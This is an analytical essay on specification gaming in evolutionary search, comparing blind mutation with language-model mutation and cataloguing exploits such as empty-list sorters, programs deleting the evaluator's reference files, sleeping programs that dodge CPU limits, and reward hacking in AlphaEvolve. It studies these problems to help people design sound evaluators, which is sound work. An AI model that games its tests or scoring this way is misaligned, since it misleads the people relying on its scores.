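# Specification gaming by blind mutation and by language-model mutation

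## Evolutionary search and specification gaming

Evolutionary search is a family of computer methods for designing things by trial and selection. The computer starts with one or more candidate solutions, makes changed copies of them, scores the copies, and builds the next round from those that scored well. Engineers have used it to design antennas, optical lenses and quantum circuits, and in the last few years researchers have combined it with language models to find new algorithms and new mathematical constructions. The user only needs to know how to score a solution, not what a good one looks like. But the score only approximates what the user wants, and the search often finds solutions that score well without being what the user wanted.

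### One cycle of the search

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) lists replication, variation and selection as the three ingredients evolution needs. All three are easy to implement in a computer. A program can replicate a data structure by copying it in memory, vary it by changing some of its elements, and select among the copies with a rule that compares their scores.

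Each cycle of the search begins by picking a candidate as the parent. A *mutation operator* changes the parent to produce a child, or *proposal*. An *evaluator*, which may be a test suite, a simulator or a few lines of arithmetic, scores the proposal. *Selection*, the rule that decides from the scores which candidates survive, then keeps the child as a possible future parent or drops it. The cycle repeats until the budget runs out, and one complete search from one random seed is a *run*. *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs* (2026) describes the newest language-model systems in nearly the same steps.

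Suppose the task is to find a walking gait for a legged robot. The evaluator could measure how far each simulated robot gets before it falls, and the algorithm would breed from those that got farthest. Their offspring should walk even better, provided that distance is a good measure of walking ability.

When the candidates are computer programs, the method is called *genetic programming*. In the version popularised by the computer scientist John Koza, each program is a tree, with functions such as addition at the branching points and variables and constants at the leaves, and mutation alters pieces of the tree (Lissovoi and Oliveto, 2018, *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming*).

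### The (1+1) loop

Most practical systems keep a large pool of candidates. The simplest version keeps one, the *incumbent*, and gives it one child at a time, hence the name (1+1). Wagner and Neumann (2011), in *Computational Complexity Results for Genetic Programming and the Sorting Problem*, write it out in a form close to this, where f(X) is the score of program X and higher is better:

1. Start with some program X as the incumbent.
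2. Copy X and mutate the copy to get a child, X′.
3. Score the child.
4. If f(X′) > f(X), the child becomes the incumbent. Otherwise discard it.
5. Go back to step 2.

The mutation operator substitutes, inserts or deletes a leaf of the tree, with both the type of edit and its location chosen at random. One variant makes a single edit per child. Another makes a random number of edits, at least one and two on average, so that a child can occasionally differ more from its parent.

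Under the strict rule in step 4, a child replaces its parent only if it scores better. Lissovoi and Oliveto also describe a lenient rule that lets the child replace its parent when they tie, so the search can drift among programs with the same score.

Even this bare loop is sensitive to how the evaluator measures success. Wagner and Neumann used it to sort the numbers 1 to n and tried five measures of sortedness. When the score was the number of pairs in the right order, they proved that the expected time to a solution grows no faster than n³ times the largest tree size. With each of the other four, such as the number of elements in their correct place, they found starting points from which the loop gets stuck forever or needs exponential time. All five measures give the sorted list the best score, but they differ in how much partial credit they give to other lists.

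### Specification gaming in a sorting task

A worse problem arises when something the user did not want also gets the best score. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". They blame the task specification, not the algorithm that optimises it.

Many authors also call specification gaming "reward hacking". Some distinguish the two terms. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reserves "reward hacking" for what a model learns during training and studies "specification gaming" in models already in use. This distinction is hard to apply to evolutionary search, where a score guides the search but need not train any model, and researchers in the field use both terms for the same phenomenon.

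An invented example shows how easily an evaluator can be gamed. A user wants a program that sorts lists of numbers and starts from one that returns its input unchanged. The evaluator runs each candidate on the list 4, 2, 3, 1 and counts the pairs of numbers in the output, adjacent or not, in which the larger comes first. Zero is a perfect score. The last column of the table gives the number of pairs in which the smaller number comes first, which is discussed below.

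| Candidate program | Output | Out-of-order pairs (fewer is better) | In-order pairs (more is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the list unchanged | 4, 2, 3, 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Makes one pass, swapping neighbours that are out of order | 2, 3, 1, 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Repeats that pass until nothing changes | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Returns an empty list | nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Ignores the input and counts from 1 to 10 | 1, 2, … 10 | 0 | 45 |

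An empty list has no pairs out of order, so a program that returns one scores zero, the same as a real sorting program. Such a program is an *exploit*, meaning a candidate, or a feature of one, that gains score through a flaw in the evaluator. In a (1+1) loop with the strict rule, whichever of the two programs appears first is never replaced, because no score can beat zero. The exploit is easier to reach because it takes one statement, while a sorting program needs a loop, a comparison and a swap, correctly arranged. Lehman, Clune and colleagues observe that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than doing the task, and their collection includes a real program-repair system that returned an empty list in this way.

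The obvious repair is to reward programs for the number of pairs in the right order. Wagner and Neumann did this, and they note that incomplete lists then need no special treatment. It works because in their setup no number can count twice or come from outside the set. Without that restriction, as the last row of the table shows, a program can score 45 by counting to ten, while correct sorting earns 6. For two measures where a low score was good, Wagner and Neumann gave every incomplete list a score of n+1, which is worse than any complete list can get.

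A better fix for the invented task is to check first that the output contains exactly the numbers in the input. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026), which evolved rules for what a language model should drop from its working memory, also recommends checking outputs directly. Its search had exploited a single gap in two quite different ways, so it advises checking the shape and number of the outputs rather than relying on the final score to reveal a problem. Such gaps are still common. According to *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), the evaluator in a current benchmark for scheduling database transactions does not check that a schedule covers the whole workload, so a partial schedule passes.

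Even with the check in place, a program that prints 1, 2, 3, 4 whatever its input would score perfectly, because there is only one test list. To catch this, the user needs a *held-out test*. The search never receives a score from this test, and the user runs it afterwards to see whether a gain is real.

### A language model as the mutation operator

The (1+1) loop doesn't depend on where the child comes from, so a language model can replace the random edit. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) built such a loop in *Understanding the Importance of Evolutionary Search in Automated Heuristic Design*. It puts the best program so far into a prompt, asks the model for another version, scores the answer, and keeps it if the score improves. They also asked GPT-3.5 repeatedly for fresh programs without the loop. Even 100,000 requests left it well short of the best known results, and the simple loop did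 better on average with less than a tenth of the requests. GPT-3.5 is an old model and a stronger one might need less help, but selection clearly improved the results here.

*EvoMO-SR* (2026) describes the reverse swap in a system that uses a language model as the operator to evolve formulas that fit data. Its developers replaced the model with a classic random operator, which swaps a piece of the formula for a randomly generated one, and left the rest of the loop unchanged. Accuracy got worse. The classic operator performs *blind mutation*, whose changes do not depend on the task, the evaluator or the likely effect on the score. The language model performs *semantically informed mutation*, which uses the meaning of the code, the task description or feedback.

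Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is the clearest example of what the model has to work with. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the user supplies a problem statement in ordinary language, an initial program, which can be naive, and an evaluation function, which the system cannot modify. In each cycle, the system draws a parent program and a few others for inspiration from a database of earlier programs, then assembles a prompt.

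*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) includes a sample prompt for improving a program that trains an image classifier. The prompt contains an earlier program with 79.6% accuracy, the current program with 86.2% accuracy, a request for a new idea, and rules for writing the edit. The model first explains that the network is too simple and needs more capacity, along with some regularisation to keep it from fitting the training data too closely. It then writes the edits, each quoting a passage of the existing code and giving its replacement. AlphaEvolve applies the edits, runs the evaluator, and stores the child program and its scores in the database. A random mutation operator would use none of this information and would alter the same program tree in the same way whether the last score was high or low.

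Locking the evaluation function offers limited protection against specification gaming. In the sorting task, the program that returned an empty list gamed its evaluator without modifying it.

### From genetic programming to AlphaEvolve

Genetic programming supplied the loop of mutation and selection, but nearly all its methods changed code at random. *Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) replaced the random operator with a language model trained on programmers' code changes. The model could repair five planted bugs in a single step, while 100,000 random mutations produced no repair. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, which fed the best programs back to a fixed model about a million times and found a larger cap set (a set of points with no three in a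 line) in eight dimensions than any previously known. AlphaEvolve works on whole files of hundreds of lines instead of FunSearch's single functions of 10 to 20 lines, and it needs thousands of samples rather than millions.

The approach is no longer confined to research groups. Google Cloud made AlphaEvolve generally available in July 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Google Cloud makes AlphaEvolve generally available*), and several open-source systems work the same way. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four of these. On competitive programming problems, they took the programs that had raised the public score and rescored them on the contest's private tests. Two of the four systems had overfitted (fitted the public tests at the expense of the private ones) on at least 30% of the problems checked. On one problem, a system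 lost 1,610 rating points on the private tests while its public score rose. This overfitting is milder than returning an empty list, but it also leaves the user with a rising score and no better program.

### What the change of operator might change

Bäuerle and colleagues followed 11 mathematicians through more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months and found that reward hacking was a frequent failure. They think the exploits can be "particularly ingenious" because a language model writes the mutations. In one case, the evolved program created a new kind of list and redefined what its length meant. Their explanation may well be right, but the study didn't compare language-model mutation with random mutation, and blind mutation also has a long record of ingenious exploits. The claim also combines three questions that could have different answers.

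Language-model mutation produces more edits that run and do something sensible than blind mutation does, so it should find both exploits and genuine solutions sooner. Comparing the two therefore requires knowing both how many proposals precede the first exploit and whether the search finds a genuine solution before that exploit.

When a language model's edit exploits a flaw in the scoring rule, it can be hard to tell whether the model did so deliberately. A random edit that empties the list is an accident that selection kept. A model whose prompt described the pair-counting rule might write the same line because an empty list would score well under that rule, or it might have made a mistake. The program and its score are the same in all of these cases, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as the model's stated reasoning or what happens when the prompt changes.

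Exploits found by language-model mutation may also be harder to notice. Anyone who opens a three-line sorting program can see that it returns nothing. AlphaEvolve's programs often run to thousands of lines, and Bäuerle and colleagues found that their mathematicians mostly judged progress from score charts, pictures and the constructions the programs produced, because reading the code took too long.

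## What makes a mutation blind or semantically informed

Given the same parent twice, a mutation operator will usually produce two different children, so the way to describe an operator is by the chance it gives to each possible child. Liventsev, Härmä and Petković (2021), in *Neurogenetic Programming Framework for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, write genetic operators in this form, as probability distributions over children given their parents, and use the word "mutation" for those that depend on only one parent. A language model can also use things besides the parent, so the distribution needs one more term:

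q(child | parent, information)

*Parent* here means the program's bare structure, with its names treated as arbitrary labels. *Information* means anything about what the program is for, how the evaluator scores it, or what a change is likely to do to the score. An operator is blind if the information makes no difference to the chance of any child:

q(child | parent, information) = q(child | parent)

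One can check this by keeping the parent and changing the task or the evaluator. In the sorting task, a blind operator has some chance of turning the program that returns its list unchanged into the program that returns an empty list. That chance stays the same if the user repairs the evaluator so that empty lists get the worst score, decides to sort in descending order, or wants a spell-checker instead.

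The definition covers only one step of the search. A search with blind mutation still adapts to its evaluator, because it uses scores to select which programs become parents.

### Blind does not mean uniform

A blind operator need not give every child the same chance, and almost none do. One operator described by Liventsev and colleagues goes through the program token by token (a token is one symbol or keyword) and, with a fixed probability, replaces each with a random token from the programming language. Suppose the program has 10 tokens, the language has 20, and the probability is 0.1. A particular replacement at a particular place then has a chance of 0.1/20 = 0.005, and any token stays as it was with a chance of 0.905. The chance of producing a particular child that differs from its parent by one token is therefore 0.005 × 0.905⁹, or about 1 in 490. For a particular child that differs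 by two tokens, it is about 1 in 89,000. Each child close to the parent is much more likely than one further away, but these chances don't depend on the score.

Random subtree mutation, which replaces a randomly chosen piece of the program tree with a randomly grown one, is biased toward small edits when every function in the tree takes two inputs. A tree with n such functions has n + 1 leaves, so more than half of the nodes that could be chosen are leaves.

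A mutation operator's bias can favour an exploit. An operator that often deletes code will often produce the program that returns an empty list. The operator is still blind, because it would produce that program just as often if the evaluator gave empty lists a low score.

The word "blind" goes back to the psychologist Donald Campbell, who argued in 1960 that creative thought works by blind variation and selective retention, in which people generate ideas blindly and keep the ones that work. According to *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* (Simonton, 2022), Campbell gave examples and criteria for blindness but no precise definition, and never required the variations to be random. Simonton had earlier equated blindness with randomness and now calls that a mistake. He lists scans and grid searches among the sources of blind variation, and these need not involve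 chance. A program that tried every possible edit in alphabetical order would also be blind.

Kronfeldner (2009), in *Darwinian 'blind' hypothesis formation revisited*, distinguishes three meanings people have given to "blind" variation. Variation is *random* if all variants are equally likely. It is *undirected* if a variant's usefulness does not affect how likely it is to appear. It is *unjustified* if nobody knows in advance whether the variant will be worthwhile.

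Biological mutation is undirected, but not all mutations are equally likely. Some regions of a genome mutate more often than others, and ultraviolet light can raise the rate. Kronfeldner quotes a formal test from the philosopher Elliott Sober. Let u be the probability that gene variant A mutates into variant a, and v the probability of the reverse. Mutation is directed if u is greater than v *because* a is fitter than A. The inequality alone doesn't show that mutation is directed, since chemistry might favour one change for reasons unrelated to fitness. Kronfeldner therefore criticises Campbell for writing that correct trials are no more likely than incorrect ones, which suggests that blindness requires equal odds.

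Campbell later tried "unjustified" as a replacement for "blind", and Simonton's current definition is close to that. Simonton measures blindness on a scale from 0 to 1, by how little the creator knows beforehand about an idea's usefulness. When James Watson worked out how the four DNA bases pair up, there were four possible arrangements and one had to fit, so Simonton puts Watson's prior knowledge of each at about a quarter.

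That may be a good way to think about creativity, but it is a poor way to separate mutation operators. We run the evaluator because we don't know a proposal's score in advance, so nearly all of a language model's edits would count as blind to some degree. "Undirected" is a more useful term, since it applies to random tree edits but not to edits that a model makes because they seem likely to work. Directedness also comes in degrees, as Kronfeldner notes, and undirectedness is its absence. We can measure directedness as the mutual information between the child and the information, given the parent. This is zero for a blind operator and grows as the information has more influence on the child.

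### What a language model can draw on

A language model may have several sources of information, and they differ in how much they reveal about the evaluator. In rough order from least to most:

1. Its training on human code. The model has learned what changes programmers tend to make to a given kind of program. The operator in *Evolution through Large Models* had little else to go on. Lehman and colleagues prompted it with the current program and one of three stock messages, such as "Small change to make_walker function", none of which stated a goal or a score.
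2. The task text. "Sort this list" describes what the user wants. It need not reveal how the evaluator measures success.
3. Scores and error messages. Siper, Khalifa and Togelius (2027), in *ELMER*, evolved trading rules with a model whose prompt included the parent's score and seven statistics from simulated trading. An error message can be more revealing than a score: "expected 4 numbers, got 0" gives away one of the evaluator's checks.
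4. Past candidates with their scores. From several scored programs side by side, a model can infer what the evaluator rewards. If programs that dropped a few numbers scored better than those that kept them all, dropping every number is the obvious next step.
5. The evaluator's source code. A model that can read the pair-counting loop can work out that nothing checks the length of the output, before any candidate has returned a short list.

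The order is only rough. A task text that spells out the scoring rule may give away as much as the source code does.

Training on human code differs from the other items on this list because it happened before the search and usually had nothing to do with the task. Bickhard and Campbell (2003) argue in *Variations in Variation and Selection* that a process can meet a requirement without selection only by luck or through prior guidance, and that prior guidance must come from luck or from earlier selection. On this view, a model's skill at editing code comes mostly from other people's trial and error. Programmers tried many changes and kept the ones that worked, and the model learned from what they kept.

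Campbell had said something similar about the Logic Theorist, an early theorem-proving program that used rules of thumb to narrow its search. A passage quoted in the blog post *Blind Variation as Heuristics that May Fail?* (2020) describes such selectivity as "already achieved wisdom". Anything new must still come from blind search among the remaining options. The same operator can therefore be well informed about one thing and blind about another. A model's training covers a lot about how sorting programs work, but probably nothing about a bug in an evaluator written last week.

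Information in a prompt doesn't necessarily affect the proposals. Siper and colleagues asked a small language model for mutations of low, medium or high strength, then measured how often the trading signals of parent and child differed. When the prompt contained the strength words but the model hadn't been trained to connect them to measured behaviour, the correlation between the requested strength and the actual difference was only 0.018. Training on examples with measured differences raised it to 0.310, and further training on pairs of better and worse responses raised it to 0.824. A larger model might well have followed the words without this training. Still, the contents of a prompt give only an upper limit on how informed the operator is.

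### "Semantic mutation" in genetic programming

Genetic programming had a different kind of "semantic mutation" before language models. In that literature, a program's semantics are the outputs it gives for a set of inputs. *Deep Learning-Based Operators for Evolutionary Algorithms* (Shem-Tov, Sipper and Elyasaf, 2024) summarises a version by Uy and colleagues, a form of subtree mutation that replaces a subtree only if the new one's semantics differ from the old one's by an amount within a set range. This check is meant to make changes gradual, since a small edit to a program's text can transform what it does.

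Suppose the old subtree computes x + x, which gives 2, 4 and 6 for the inputs 1, 2 and 3. If the range excludes zero, the operator rejects 2x as a replacement because its outputs are identical. It might accept x + x + 0.1, but it would reject x¹⁰, which gives 1, 1,024 and 59,049.

This operator compares new code with old code, never with the right answer. If the user changes the desired outputs but not the inputs, the probability of producing each child stays the same, so semantic mutation in Uy's sense is blind. In the sorting task, it might well reject a change from returning four numbers to returning none, but only because the change is big, and it would also reject an equally big change that fixed the program.

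When the operator is a language model, "semantic" refers to what the code means to a reader, including what the names stand for, what a familiar pattern of statements is for, and what the author was probably trying to do. The two senses now sometimes occur together. For example, Siper and colleagues use "semantic mutation" for a language model's rewriting of a trading rule in English, and they judge the size of the change by input-output behaviour.

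### Four hard cases

Siper and colleagues compared their model with a hand-designed operator that edits syntax trees. It has several types of edit, such as changing a parameter, replacing a comparison or swapping a subtree, and each type has a weight. The designers knew that the programs were trading rules and presumably chose the edits with that in mind, so their knowledge biases the mutations. But if the weights stay fixed during the run, the operator is still blind, because nothing about the current task or evaluator can alter them.

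A language model's training also comes before the run, but that doesn't make its mutations blind, because the model can apply its training differently depending on the surrounding code. A fixed weight applies equally to every comparison in every program, while a language model can change a comparison one way in a sorting loop and another way in a trading rule.

A mutation operator whose rate adapts to scores is harder to classify. Many evolutionary algorithms make larger changes when progress stalls and smaller ones when it resumes. Such an operator is not blind, since a different evaluator would give different scores and therefore different rates. But the scores affect only how much the operator changes, not what it changes.

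Liventsev and colleagues built a system with seven operators, some of which combine two parents. It learns from the scores how often to use each operator. If the seven start with equal weights, this learning can make any given child of given parents at most seven times as likely, by shifting all the weight to one operator. An exploit's chance per proposal could rise from one in a million to about one in 143,000. Shem-Tov and colleagues built an operator without that limit. It hides some nodes of the program tree, and a neural network fills them in. During the run, the network learns from improvements in the score which replacements to choose. It could come to favour a particular exploit, but only after edits in that direction had already raised the score.

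These operators are best called *score-adaptive*. They are directed in Kronfeldner's sense, but they use the score only as a number, whereas a semantically informed operator can relate it to what the code does.

Another hard case is a model told only to "mutate" the program and given no task, and the prompts in *Evolution through Large Models* come close to this. Such a model is semantically informed, if only weakly, because the meaning of names counts as information. The name sort_list describes the function's task, and even "make_walker" indicates that the program should make something that walks. If sort_list is renamed shuffle_list, a tree operator will edit it exactly as before, but a language model probably won't. Secretly replacing the evaluator doesn't reveal this difference. The prompt and the odds of every child stay the same, so by that check the model is as blind as a tree operator.

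If we replace the names with meaningless ones, calling the function f and its variables a, b and c, they no longer carry any information. Then q depends only on the structure of the parent, and the equation for blindness holds. This is a problem for the formula because a loop that compares two items and swaps them is recognisable as a sort whatever its variables are called, and a good model will still favour edits that help the program sort.

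The formula omits Sober's "because". An operator counts as blind only if it also makes no edit more likely *because* of what that edit would make the program do. One can test this with two parents whose code is nearly identical. Suppose that one compares item i with item j, and the other mistakenly compares item i with itself. A tree operator that replaces variables at a fixed rate will replace them equally often in both. A model that recognises a broken sort will mostly repair the mistake. Meaningless names therefore make a language model less informed without making it blind, and redacting other cues one at a time can show how much each matters.

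### The argument that informed mutation games more

There is a serious objection to each of the three premises behind the common expectation that a language model will game its evaluator more than random edits would.

1. *The operator's knowledge covers the flaw.* A model that has learned from a large body of human code can work out that an empty list or a stored answer would pass the sorting test. The objection is that many flaws are peculiar to one simulator or one script and resemble nothing in the training data, and a model whose proposals converge on familiar code may never touch them. Random mutation can in principle search any space of programs, as Lehman and colleagues point out.
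2. *A request for a higher score shifts proposals towards the flaw.* An empty list is a bad answer to "sort these numbers" and a perfect answer to "reduce the number of out-of-order pairs". The objection is that the same request also shifts proposals towards real improvements, and that a model may infer what the user wants and avoid an exploit that a random edit would stumble into.
3. *Selection keeps the result.* An exploit that scores well survives and becomes a parent, whatever produced it. The objection is that selection keeps the exploits of blind mutation just as readily. It also keeps a real solution with the best possible score, if informed mutation finds that first.

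Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. The premise about requests compares a model's behavior with and without a request for a higher score. To compare a language model with blind mutation, as the conclusion does, one also needs to know how often the blind operator finds the exploit.

Suppose a deletion-prone blind operator turns the unchanged-list program into the empty-list program once in 50 proposals. Suppose also that a language model does so once in 10,000 proposals when prompted for a sorted list, and once in 500 when prompted for fewer out-of-order pairs. The blind operator produces this exploit ten times as often as the model does with the second prompt, even though the model's knowledge covers the flaw, that prompt makes the exploit 20 times as likely as the first does, and selection will keep it.

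But a language model is probably more likely than blind mutation to find an exploit that requires several matching edits. With the token-replacing operator described above, the chance of making five particular changes in one step is about 1 in 500 billion. Blind mutation would have to reach the exploit through intermediate programs that survive selection, while a language model that recognises the flaw can write all five changes at once. The argument is much more convincing for exploits of this kind than for those that require only one deletion.

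## Exploits found by blind mutation in digital evolution

Blind mutation has found many flaws in evaluators, although it cannot recognise them. For years, researchers mostly shared stories about such results by word of mouth. Lehman and colleagues asked for these stories on mailing lists for digital evolution (evolution that runs inside a computer), received 90 submissions and published 32, with the contributors as co-authors. Some of the 32 describe unexpected valid solutions or parallels with biology, and most of the others describe exploits.

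Some of these experiments used more than mutation to produce variation. Karl Sims, for example, produced about 40% of the offspring of his simulated creatures by mutation alone and the rest by joining pieces of two parents. His program chose the joining points at random, so this step was as blind as mutation.

### Creatures that fell over

In 1994 Sims evolved simulated creatures' bodies together with the small control networks that drove their joints. Each body was made of connected blocks. To select for walking, Sims scored each creature's average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The early winners were tall, rigid and unable to walk. They fell over, and some added a somersault that carried them further.

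Falling counted as movement because a falling body does move sideways. Suppose a uniform pole of height h topples while its foot stays put, and its score is the average horizontal speed of its centre of mass over ten seconds. The centre of mass ends up h/2 to one side, so the average speed is h/20. A 2-metre pole scores 0.1 metres per second and a 10-metre pole scores 0.5 without any moving parts, whereas walking needs several joints that push in the right order.

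Sims closed the exploit by first running the simulation without friction or muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass stopped sinking. A tall creature was therefore already lying on the ground when scoring began.

Peter Krčah later evolved similar creatures to jump, scoring each by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm. Occasionally a run produced a tall tower that never moved but scored well because its centre of gravity was high from the start. Krčah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that started lowest, so that a motionless tower would score nothing.

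The next experiments produced some very tall creatures that scored almost ten times better. When Krčah watched them, he saw that each was a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked its foot off the ground and toppled head first, and the foot swung into the air. The evaluator measured jumps by the block that had started lowest, which was the foot, so it recorded an enormous jump.

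Krčah's patch blocked one way of turning height into score but left another open, and Lehman and colleagues don't record a fix for the second exploit. One possible fix is the measure Sims used for jumping, the height of the creature's lowest part, provided that the evaluator recalculates which part is lowest at each moment. While the pole's foot is in the air, its head is near the ground, so the score would be close to zero.

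### Bugs in the simulated physics

The falling creatures exploited a flaw in the scoring, but in other cases the flaw was in the simulated physics. Sims's first simulator used the Euler method, which moves everything forward in short time steps and treats speeds and forces as constant within each step. The errors are small for slow movements but build up for fast ones. For a simple oscillating part, each step multiplies the energy by 1 + (ωΔt)², where ω is the rate of oscillation and Δt is the length of the step. A step therefore adds 0.01% to the energy if ωΔt is 0.01, and 25% if it is 0.5.

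Some of the creatures Sims evolved to swim twitched small body parts very quickly, which gave them free energy that drove them through the water at impossible speeds. Some of the others, evolved to jump, knocked two of their own corners together, which triggered an error in the collision code that threw them into the air. Sims patched both flaws, and the creatures then evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

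To save computing time, the simulator for Nick Cheney's soft robots used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, which it estimated were more stable. The evolutionary search exploited this by producing robots with only a few cells. During the long steps, their lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision and pushed them back up. This made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. Fixing the problem required more damping on contact with the ground, a larger minimum robot size, and a different rule for choosing the time step.

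Using an off-the-shelf physics engine instead of writing one does not remove the problem. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies*, which reimplements Sims's work on ordinary PCs, warns of deficiencies in such engines. The developers of NERO, a video game whose robots evolve while people play, ran into one. Players place walls around their robots so that the robots learn to find a way round. During development, the robots consistently evolved a wiggle that carried them up and over the vertical walls. Lehman and colleagues don't give the scoring formula, but it evidently rewarded getting past the wall by any route. A little-known bug in the Torque game engine made the climbing possible. After the team fixed it, the robots walked round the walls.

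### Aircraft brakes that overflowed the force calculation

In *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, Feldt (1998) evolved a control program for a system that stops aircraft on a runway. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums of tape, and a computer controls the brake pressure on the drums. The program ran after every 10 metres of cable and set the pressure for the next 10. It had to stop the aircraft within 335 metres without putting more than 360 kilonewtons on the cable, subjecting the pilot to more than 2.8 g or overloading the aircraft's structure. A simulator modelled the braking, and the evaluator turned the results into penalties, with zero as a perfect score.

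Feldt expected a long search, but according to Lehman and colleagues, nearly perfect programs appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. Feldt could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm and began to suspect the simulator. The programs were braking so hard that the force on the hook became too large for the computer to store, and the stored value sometimes rolled over to zero. The evaluator scored zero force as no strain on the aircraft, cable or pilot, although a real aircraft would have experienced an enormous force.

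This explanation is incomplete, because a force of zero would not stop an aircraft, and the evaluator penalised programs that failed to stop it. Presumably the overflow affected the force used in the score but not the force that slowed the simulated aircraft. Lehman and colleagues don't say whether this is what happened or how Feldt closed the exploit.

The overflow had made this kind of task look almost trivial, but it was probably gone by the time of the published experiment, whose results were far from perfect. Feldt tested the best program from each of 80 runs on 10,000 simulated landings each. The best of the 80 failed 392 landings, the average program about 1,300 and the worst 3,609. *Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability* (Feldt, 2002) concludes that the task was too hard for the evolutionary algorithm.

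Those 10,000 landings were far more thorough than the 25 that guided each search, but they ran in the same simulator. If the overflow had still been there, the same bad programs could have passed the larger test. A held-out test catches an exploit only if the test doesn't share the flaw. Feldt calls the evaluation environment a single point of failure, since every evolved program depends on it.

### Program repair

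GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to their code. Forrest, Nguyen and colleagues explain in *A Genetic Programming Approach to Automated Software Repair* that it scores each candidate using tests that trigger the bug and tests that check whether the program still does what it should. The more tests a candidate passes, the more offspring it is likely to have.

The empty-list example is based on a real case at MIT Lincoln Lab, which tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program and tested only whether the output was in order. People write such tests with human programmers in mind. The testers had seen no need to check for empty output, because a human would be unlikely to submit a sorting program that returns nothing.

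In another experiment, the evaluator compared each program's output with the correct output, which it read from text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, although they were obviously still broken. One program had deleted the text files when it ran. With the files missing, the evaluator gave perfect scores to that program and to all the others in the population.

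This exploit was more disruptive than the empty list because it changed the evaluator for every candidate. Once every program had the same score, selection could no longer favor any of them. The exploit was also harder to trace, since most of the programs with perfect scores had done nothing to cause them. Lehman and colleagues don't describe the mutation that made a program delete files, so it is impossible to tell whether this took one lucky edit or several.

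A third project limited how much processor time a candidate could use. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which used no processor time. The limit was meant to prevent endless computation, but it didn't measure elapsed time.

Changing the score or forbidding certain behaviour eventually led to real repairs in all three cases. The natural precautions are to keep the reference files where candidates cannot write and, for the sleeping programs, to limit elapsed time.

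### A tic-tac-toe player that crashed its opponents

In 1997 students in an AI class at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One entry was an evolved neural network that took the board state as input and produced the coordinates of its move as output. Its output units used an exponential function, which let it select squares at almost any distance.

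The search found that a very distant opening move won many games. The opponents enlarged their record of the board to include the new square, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a forfeit.

The exponential function made such moves easy to reach. If a unit computes eˣ, an input of 2 gives a move about 7 squares away, and an input of 14 gives one about 1.2 million squares away. A board that extends that far in both directions has more than a trillion squares. A modest change to a few connection weights could therefore turn an ordinary move into one that required a board too large for any 1997 computer to store.

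This case needs a broad definition of the evaluator that includes the other players, because their behaviour determined the score. The competition's rules permitted the move and awarded the win, so the flaw was in the other players' memory management. Lehman and colleagues record no fix. Limiting the distance of a move would have worked, as would opponents that stored only the occupied squares.

### Solutions that no expert would propose

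Many of the remaining exploits in the collection turn on something that an expert would have taken for granted.

| What evolved | What the evaluator scored | Exploit | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system of lenses | Performance under the formal specification | One lens was more than 20 metres thick | No fix recorded |
| An arrangement of carbon atoms | Low energy in a physicists' model | Every atom sat at the same point | The physicists patched the model, and the next results broke another physical law |
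| A map of underground rock | A standard geological measure of how waves align | Chaotic piles of many-sided rocks | An expert rejected the maps |
| Networks meant to learn which foods were poisonous | Eating food and avoiding poison | The networks ignored the food and alternated between eating and not eating | The researchers randomised the order, which had always alternated |
| A player of the Atari game Q*bert | Points in the game | A sequence of moves made the game award points without end | No fix recorded |

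The carbon project ended in an argument over why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, with the evolutionary team objecting that the physicists' model allowed it. The physicists gave up on the collaboration after the second failure.

The Q*bert player exploited a bug to raise the record from about 24,000 points to nearly a million. The game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know about the bug. This counts as specification gaming if the researchers were using points to measure how well a program plays, but not if they only wanted a high score.

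An absurd-looking result can also be genuine. When Babak Hodjat tested an evolutionary platform on a signal-routing problem, it returned solutions that seemed to have too few rules to work. The experimenters suspected an exploit and checked one solution on every possible input. It was correct each time because it used the order in which the system evaluated its rules. In another experiment, Antoine Cully's team searched for ways for a six-legged robot to walk with every possible amount of foot contact. They assumed it couldn't walk without its feet ever touching the ground, but the search found a gait in which the robot lay on its back and walked on its elbows.

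### How blind mutation reaches an exploit

Blind mutation can find rare flaws partly because each evaluation takes little compute. In Feldt's published experiment, each run had 1,000 programs and lasted 200 generations, so the 80 runs scored about 16 million programs. Each program faced 25 simulated landings, which makes 400 million landings in five days, or more than 900 a second. If each new program had a one-in-a-million chance of hitting a particular flaw, a single run of 200,000 programs would hit it with a probability of about 18%, and the 80 runs together almost certainly would.

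Sims had far fewer attempts, at most 30,000 per run (300 creatures over 100 generations), and a run took about three hours on a 32-processor machine. That was enough to produce the falling creatures because selection could keep each small increase in height and build on it. By the formula above, a pole that is 10% taller scores 10% more.

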